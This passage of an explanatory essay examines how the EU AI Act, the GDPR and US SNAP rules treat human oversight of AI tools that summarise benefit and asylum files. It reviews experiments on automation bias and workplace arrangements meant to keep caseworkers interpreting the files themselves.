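The EU AI Act regulates systems by their intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including public authorities' use of software to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

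Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't take an eligibility tool out of the high-risk category just by adding a person who approves each result. By contrast, human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

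Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. The only thing the list mentions interpreting is the output. A caseworker could correctly interpret "lives and eats with family" and still not know what Ms A told the interviewer. A caseworker trained to understand the tool's limits should know that it can omit things, but Article 14 doesn't require them to read the file in each case.

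Annex III does mention interpretation in its entry on courts, which covers software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. This entry is the clearest sign in these laws that legislators regard help with interpretation as risky even when a judge makes the final decision. But the European Commission reads "judicial authority" to exclude administrative bodies that merely resemble courts. Ms A's caseworker also interprets facts and law, yet the agency's software would come under the entry on benefits, where the issue is whether it evaluates eligibility.

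### How a summarising tool can avoid the high-risk category

Even if a system's purpose is on the list, Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets one of four conditions. The two most relevant here are performing a narrow procedural task and performing a preparatory task for an assessment. The rationale, given in recital 53 of the Act, is that such a system doesn't affect the substance of the decision. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system later, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

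The European Commission gives examples of how it would classify systems that are quite similar to each other.

| What the software is intended to do | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Answer a case handler's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Answer legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Summarise medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
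| Produce neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt |
| Produce asylum summaries that assess credibility or link statements to the law | High-risk |
| Summarise or select the key arguments in a court transcript | Possibly high-risk |

A tool that produces lines like "lives and eats with family" would probably be exempt, since it offers no evaluation or advice. The better summary suggested earlier, which noted that nothing on file showed who buys the food, depends on the household rule. If the approach to asylum summaries also applies to benefits, a tool that relies on the rule in this way would lose its exemption. High-risk status seems right for software that does part of the interpreting. But a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties now has a reason to keep the rule out of the prompt, which will make the summaries less useful.

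Under the draft, software that organises a visa file can be exempt only if it doesn't hide documents or label any of them "less useful", because that would be a value judgement. Summarising always requires the same kind of judgement about which sentences to include, yet a summary can still be classed as neutral.

Data entry raises a similar problem. Recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. That describes both copying Ms A's address from a letter into a database and turning her interview into "household size: 2". Since the European Commission wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly, the second use should fall outside them. But the provider makes the first assessment, and a provider that thinks of both as form-filling could easily overlook the difference.

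For the medical reports, the exemption depends on a human reading the source, because the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. This is one of the few places where European officials have made something depend on whether a person goes back to the file. But once a system is exempt, the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14 on human oversight, no longer apply to the provider or to the agency that uses it. The case handler's reading therefore justifies an exemption from the rules that would have required the agency to organise proper oversight. Administrative law or the GDPR may still require the reading, but nothing in the AI Act ensures that it happens.

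### Combined tools, profiling and older software

A provider can't avoid these duties by splitting a system into harmless parts. If a summariser feeds a second model that recommends a decision, the European Commission assesses the two together, including when agents link the steps. One of its examples is a court system that extracts facts from claims, finds similar cases and suggests text for the judgment. The extraction alone could be exempt, but the combined system is high-risk. A summariser's classification may therefore depend on whether its summary goes to another program or to a caseworker, although the caseworker may rely on it just as heavily.

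None of the exemptions apply to a tool that profiles people. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is processing personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling. A tool that summarised what Ms A said about cooking probably wouldn't be profiling her, but one that added "her account appears unreliable" would be, and it would always be high-risk. Because the definition depends on the purpose of the processing, a tool like the one that understated women's needs in London care records might not count as profiling, since nobody had intended it to evaluate anyone.

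General-purpose chatbots can also fall under the rules for high-risk systems. If a provider presents its model as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the model's intended purpose. An agency that turns a general-purpose model into an eligibility tool can take on a provider's duties.

Some software falls outside the Act because it isn't AI in the legal sense. The definition requires a system that infers how to generate its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 would almost certainly fall outside the definition. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions would still apply to a scheme like that, since they cover any automated processing.

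The duties for Annex III uses were originally due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. For older systems intended for public authorities, the European Commission gives a deadline of 2 August 2030. The classification guidelines published in May 2026 are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples of exempt summaries could therefore change before anyone has to comply.

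### Who may decide a SNAP claim

The US rule for SNAP is much older and doesn't concern AI. The Food and Nutrition Act requires the state employees who certify applicants to work under a merit system, meaning the state hires and promotes them under civil-service rules, not through political favour. A federal regulation, section 272.4 of Title 7, also requires these employees to conduct the certification interviews. With limited exceptions, volunteers and others who don't work for the state agency may not conduct those interviews or certify applicants.

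For Ms A, the interview may be the most valuable part of this rule, because a public employee talks with her before the decision and can ask who buys the food. None of the European provisions guarantees her this. But the regulation doesn't require the employee who interviews her to make the decision. One merit-system employee could interview her and another could decide from a summary, without ever learning what she said.

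Requiring a public employee to make the final decision may protect people little if the employee works from an incomplete file. Virginia Eubanks describes an example from Indiana in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The state hired a group of companies led by IBM to run much of its benefits intake. Public employees still made the final decision on eligibility, but the contractors' staff handled calls and documents. Papers went missing, and people lost benefits for "failure to cooperate" even though they had sent in what the state wanted. The state cancelled the contract in 2009.

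In 2024, the US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP at the federal level, issued guidance that allowed software to do supporting work but kept interviews and eligibility decisions with merit staff. The department's broader framework for AI in public benefits carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation weakens the framework but not the staffing requirement, which comes from the statute and the regulation. Congress left the requirement in place when it made large changes to SNAP in July 2025. The requirement may not last, because some members of Congress have proposed letting states use contractors.

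### The caseworker who read one line

The five minutes that Ms A's caseworker spent on the summary would fare differently under each set of rules.

| Rules | What they require of the human part | Would the caseworker's refusal satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | Doubtful, since the interview notes stayed closed |
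| UK Article 22A | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Probably |
| AI Act, if the summariser is high-risk | Ability to understand, question and override the output | Probably, with suitable training |
| AI Act, if the summariser is exempt | No oversight duty under Article 14 | Nothing to satisfy |
| SNAP staffing rule | Interview and certification by merit-system employees | Yes, if such employees did both |

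Most of these rules concern the last step, where a person accepts, changes or makes the decision. Few depend on who interpreted the file before that. The main exceptions are the European regulators' phrase about all relevant data, the Dutch questions that build on it, and the entry on courts in Annex III. Of these, only the entry on courts is legislation, and it doesn't cover caseworkers.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to concentrate on the last step. A regulator can find out whether an official had the power to refuse a draft and how many cases the official handled in a day. It is much harder to find out whether the official understood an interview, and officials could meet a duty to read every page by scrolling through the file with little thought. Lawmakers also can't list every tool that might come between an official and a file.

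Someone who cares mainly about results might accept that the laws neglect interpretation if they require the software to be accurate. The AI Act requires this of high-risk systems, but exempt summarisers are free from both that requirement and the duty of oversight. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but an accurate summary can still leave out Ms A's cooking. The exemption for neutral summaries should therefore worry people on both sides of the argument, since the Act guarantees neither a human who has read the file nor a test of what the software left out.

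## Ways of dividing the work that keep a human judgement

An agency can ask more of its caseworkers than these laws do, and how it arranges the work affects whether anyone notices what a summary left out. Some arrangements protect the official's own interpretation, others help the official check the software's, and others make it easier for someone to answer for the decision later. Few experiments on these arrangements used officials or case files, so this research is better evidence of how people treat software's output in general than of what a benefits office would gain from the arrangements.

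### Links from the summary to the file

Linking each line of a summary to its source passage helps people check it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a similar approach with 162 members of the public, who judged facts that an LLM had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had prepared about 30% of the answers to be plausible but wrong. Each participant could consult the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or an LLM's explanation of the answer.

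| What participants could consult | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| LLM explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the reported accuracy *A* and the share of answers that participants accepted, *K*. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

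½ × (1 + (*A* − *K*) / 0.3).

Reading the matching paragraphs saved time without making people worse at catching errors. Reading the explanations saved more time, but participants who did so missed most of the errors. The researchers had told the LLM to justify each answer, so a model prompted to look for faults might lead people to miss fewer errors. For answers that combined several parts of an article, people with the full text were clearly more accurate than people with an explanation.

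Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because participants with explanations rarely rejected a right answer. If only 9% of the answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored highest, at about 93%. That favours explanations if all errors count equally. In casework, though, doubting a correct line usually means spending a few minutes with the file, while missing a wrong one can mean Ms A loses her benefit.

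Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers would open it. That rate was the weakest step in the earlier calculation of how many flawed summaries reviewers correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an LLM's help, and 189 of them never clicked on a source. When the LLM was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' accuracy from 22% to 32%. On these wrong answers, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. Across all questions, those who clicked took about twice as long. People who chose to click may also have been more careful to begin with.

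A link also doesn't show the caseworker which line to doubt. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes this point about the citations in commercial tools. Highlighting has a similar limit. When people in *HoT* (2025) checked answers whose supporting facts were highlighted in the question, they recognised 84% of the correct answers as correct, but only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong.

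In Ms A's case, the link from "Eats with family" would lead the caseworker to the letter, which does say that the family eats together, but it would not show what the summary left out. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues that tools for catching factual errors do little to help readers judge how a supported claim relates to its source. An agency could also reverse the links by shading every passage of the interview notes that the summary used. Ms A's statement about cooking for herself would then stand out as unshaded, though less so in a 50-page transcript, where most of the text would be unshaded too.

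### A provisional view before the summary

If the official reads the file and records a provisional view before seeing the software's output, the official has done the interpreting. The software then provides a second reading, which might reveal something they missed.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this order in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its recommendation, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy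 effortful thinking.

Later studies mostly support reading the file first when the software is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged legal cases from testimonies. When the AI assessment was mistaken, their verdicts fitted the testimonies better if they reached them before seeing it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. This suggests that caseworkers who read a summary first can still correct their impression by reading the original notes. Participants also often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, as the Home Office's interviewees may have done.

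When the software is good, reading the file before seeing its answer can lead to worse decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, those without AI scored 75% on diagnostic cases, those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who consulted it second scored 82%. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps the AI-first group did 8.9 points better than the AI-second group. Clinicians who have settled on a diagnosis may be slow to give it up. In an exploratory analysis of only 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer switched to a different answer from the AI less often, after allowing for whether the AI was right.

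The larger drawback is the extra time. Home Office caseworkers saved 23 minutes per case with a summary, and an official who must read the whole transcript first would probably lose most of that saving. But the agency would get a record of each official's view before and after seeing the software's output. It could then count how often officials moved from a right answer to a wrong one, which an ordinary override rate doesn't show.

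*Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the separation further by giving the person no AI advice and combining human and AI judgements made independently. Judgements about whether a household has one member or two can't be averaged, but an agency could send every disagreement to a second official.

### Rival readings and stated assumptions

A tool could also set out two readings of Ms A's file. On one, she is a separate household because she cooks for herself most days. On the other, she belongs to her daughter's household because the family shares food. The tool would add that the file doesn't show who buys the food. The caseworker would have to choose between the readings and give a reason, so a person would still check the tool's work and do some of the interpretation.

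Indirect evidence suggests that visible disagreement makes people more careful. Three of the wrong explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* happened to be self-contradictory. One included the claim that Brazil holds more than two thirds of South America's population alongside figures showing that it holds about half. Participants answered correctly 30% of the time after reading a contradictory explanation and 17% of the time after a consistent one. Because there were only three such explanations, the difference could be partly due to the questions. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which making a case for and against a claim reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

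Stating the assumptions behind an output may be a less demanding way to do this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. A design that drew attention to the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Participants found a different design, based on "what if" questions, more helpful. As in the 2021 experiment, people's preferences didn't reliably show what worked, so an agency shouldn't choose a design just because its staff like it.

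For Ms A, the assumption would be something like "This draft assumes that eating together means buying and preparing food together". A caseworker who read that sentence would almost certainly see the problem. But the software has to identify the assumption first, and the models that graded the Thai bar exam mostly settled on one reading. Asking several models might not help, since their agreement could make a wrong reading harder for the caseworker to reject. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) investigates this pressure to conform in an experiment with panels of AI advisers. A tool that always offers two readings can also create doubt about a clear case, such as an applicant who lives alone.

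### A summary the applicant can correct

Ms A knows more about her dinners than anyone at the agency does. If she saw the summary before the decision, she could correct it, and someone would have to consider her explanation while it could still change the outcome. This is close to the hearing that Waldron thinks the rule of law requires. It would also make the summary easier to check, because she knows what she told the interviewer without reading a transcript.

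*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, argues for involving applicants in oversight generally. It points out that when software matches records across databases, applicants are better placed than staff to recognise that a record isn't theirs. The paper draws on existing research, a workshop and experience of challenging benefits software, but doesn't include a trial of applicants correcting summaries.

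Ms A might well leave "lives and eats with family" uncorrected, because it is true and she doesn't know that SNAP eligibility depends on who buys and prepares food together. The agency would have to send the summary with a plain question, such as "Who buys and cooks the food you eat at home?" Replies take time, and some applicants would need a translator or someone to read the summary to them. If the agency treated silence as agreement, it could make matters worse, since it could later hold the summary against people who had never understood it.

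### Deciding some files from scratch

An agency can have officials decide a random sample of files without the software and compare their decisions with the software's. Deciding this small share of cases themselves gives officials the practice they need to check the rest.

If a fault affects a share *p* of files, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

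If a fault affects 1% of files, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing the sample at two hours per file takes 600 hours, whether the agency handles 10,000 cases or a million. But a fault that affects only older people living with adult children may occur in one file in 1,000, and a sample of 300 would miss it about three times out of four. The agency would need to draw extra files from that group.

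The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, notes in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that reviewers who check a sample of decisions usually see them after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. It recommends representative samples and closer scrutiny of risky or uncertain cases. It also describes a "four-eyes" arrangement in which two people assess a case independently. Having two officials assess part of the sample this way would help with words like "customarily", which officials may interpret differently.

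Officials may also find it better to decide a few files thoroughly than to skim every output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops dealt with student grading, but a caseworker with a queue of summaries faces a similar choice.

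### Planted errors

Airports test their security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. The European Union report recommends such techniques to keep overseers alert. A benefits agency could do the same by altering a few summaries, for example by removing a sentence about who cooks, and counting how many the caseworkers correct.

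By planting known errors, an agency could estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss, which it cannot tell from the override rate alone. Two offices in an earlier example each corrected 19 flawed summaries out of 1,000. Suppose the agency plants 100 extra flaws in each office. If the first office catches 95 of them, its 19 real corrections imply about 20 flawed summaries in total (19 / 0.95), so it is missing about one. If the second catches 22, its 19 corrections imply about 86 (19 / 0.22), so it is missing about 67. The estimate depends on planted flaws being as hard to find as real ones, and the agency must first confirm that the 19 changes were genuine corrections.

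Planting flaws in files measures how well staff check them, but it improves individual decisions only by encouraging attention. The agency also has to keep planted flaws out of real decisions, either by using closed files or by stopping the case before it leaves the office. Staff may resent the test if managers use it to punish them, but they have less reason to if the agency uses the results to reduce workloads where staff often miss flaws.

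### Reasons in the official's words, and a record for appeal

Requiring officials to write the reasons keeps them doing the judging and prepares them to answer for the decision. Writing won't expose every hidden influence, as the war crimes experiment with judges showed, and a full statement can take hours in a complex appeal. A quicker option is for the official to write only the sentence that decides the case before the software drafts the rest. For Ms A, that is the sentence about who buys and prepares the food.

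Keeping a log helps make officials answerable for their decisions. The log should contain the stored summary, a list of the documents the official opened and any provisional view. The agency can store all this cheaply, although it adds to the sensitive data it must protect. Ms A's adviser could use such a log to show a court that the caseworker never saw her statement about cooking.

Only people who appeal would benefit directly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that benefits applicants often lack a lawyer, can't understand the system they are challenging and struggle with formal hearings. They add that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm. The hearing officer would need to read the original file, because an appeal decided from the stored summary would repeat the summary's omissions.

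### Moving oversight to the institution

Ben Green found that people mostly can't provide the oversight that policies ask of them, and he would give institutions the main responsibility. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

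In addition to human oversight of individual cases, the European Union report supports public evaluation and approval of tools before deployment, because a reviewer can't repair a tool that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights. It also sets out six principles that Johann Laux derives from the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for failure. They include written justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, and the right to challenge the results in court. Agencies would also have to publish tests of how well human oversight performs.

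Some errors are much easier to see at this level. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They would have senior staff correct the tool instead of relying on front-line workers to adjust each result. A caseworker can't tell from Ms A's file whether the software is refusing thousands of older people who live with their children, but an auditor with all the outcomes could find out in an afternoon.

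Experimental evidence also suggests that the institution shapes what individual overseers do. The European Union report describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training each reviewer to resist bias would do little to change those priorities. But institutional oversight can be affected by the same priorities, because an agency under pressure to cut spending may audit for overpayments and neglect wrongful refusals.

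Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of proper oversight to offset much of the efficiency agencies hope for, and they want agencies to account for that cost before buying a tool. They also suggest presuming in the applicant's favour when the agency can't provide oversight in time. That would give the agency a financial reason to employ enough reviewers, which most proposals don't do, but the agency would also pay some people who don't qualify.

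For someone who judges decisions by their results, institutional oversight is probably the better use of money. It tests accuracy directly, can correct a fault for everyone, and doesn't depend on tired people noticing missing sentences. It also partly meets the demand that someone answer for decisions, if the agency funds appeals and advisers.

But it does not provide individual justice. An agency could justify its tool, pass every audit and still refuse Ms A without anyone considering her Sunday dinners. In the audits, she would be one case in an acceptable error rate. A person would read her case only after the refusal, and only if she appealed.

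### Noticing the question about "customarily"

The arrangements would have helped Ms A to very different degrees.

| Arrangement | Would someone have noticed the question before the decision? |
|---|---|
| Links to the source | Probably not, because the letter supports "eats with family" |
| Provisional view after reading the file | Probably |
| Rival readings or stated assumptions | Yes, if the software identified the assumption |
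| Summary sent to Ms A | Only if a question about buying and cooking came with it |
| Random files decided from scratch | Only if the sample included hers and the agency waited for the result |
| Planted errors | Only if they had made the caseworker more careful |
| Reasons in the official's words | Probably |
| Log for appeal | No |
| Institutional audit | Not in her case |

Having the official read every file first is the surest option, but Ms A's case needs much less. Before the summary appears, the screen could show the caseworker one question: "Who buys and prepares this person's food, and where is this recorded in the file?" The caseworker would learn from the interview notes that she cooks for herself most days, but find nothing about who does the shopping. They would ring her, write a sentence about how the household rule applies to her answer, and only then see the summary. The system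 would store both together.

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims a year, and 3,000 come from people who live with others and whose household isn't settled by a fixed rule. If the question takes three minutes per file, it adds 150 hours a year. If one in five of these files also needs a ten-minute call, the calls add another 100. The total is 250 hours, or an average of a minute and a half for each of the 10,000 claims. Spending 20 minutes on every file before opening the summary would take more than 3,300 hours.

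These figures are invented, but the difference is large because the agency has already worked out which word in the rule needs a person to interpret it. It could save even more by asking applicants to tick a box marked "buys and prepares food separately". Ms A would then have to interpret "customarily" herself, and a caseworker would still have to decide what to make of the letter.

A fixed question can also become a formality, with caseworkers copying the same sentence into every file. To find out whether this is happening, the agency would need to check a random sample, which would take 600 hours, more than the question takes. SNAP agencies already re-examine a sample of cases for quality control, so they could add a comparison with the summaries in less time.

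Caseworkers can avoid reading the full record only when they know in advance which facts to look for. In an asylum interview, the decisive remark could be about a mosque, a cousin or a missed appointment, and no list of questions would cover every possibility, so the caseworker has to read the transcript.
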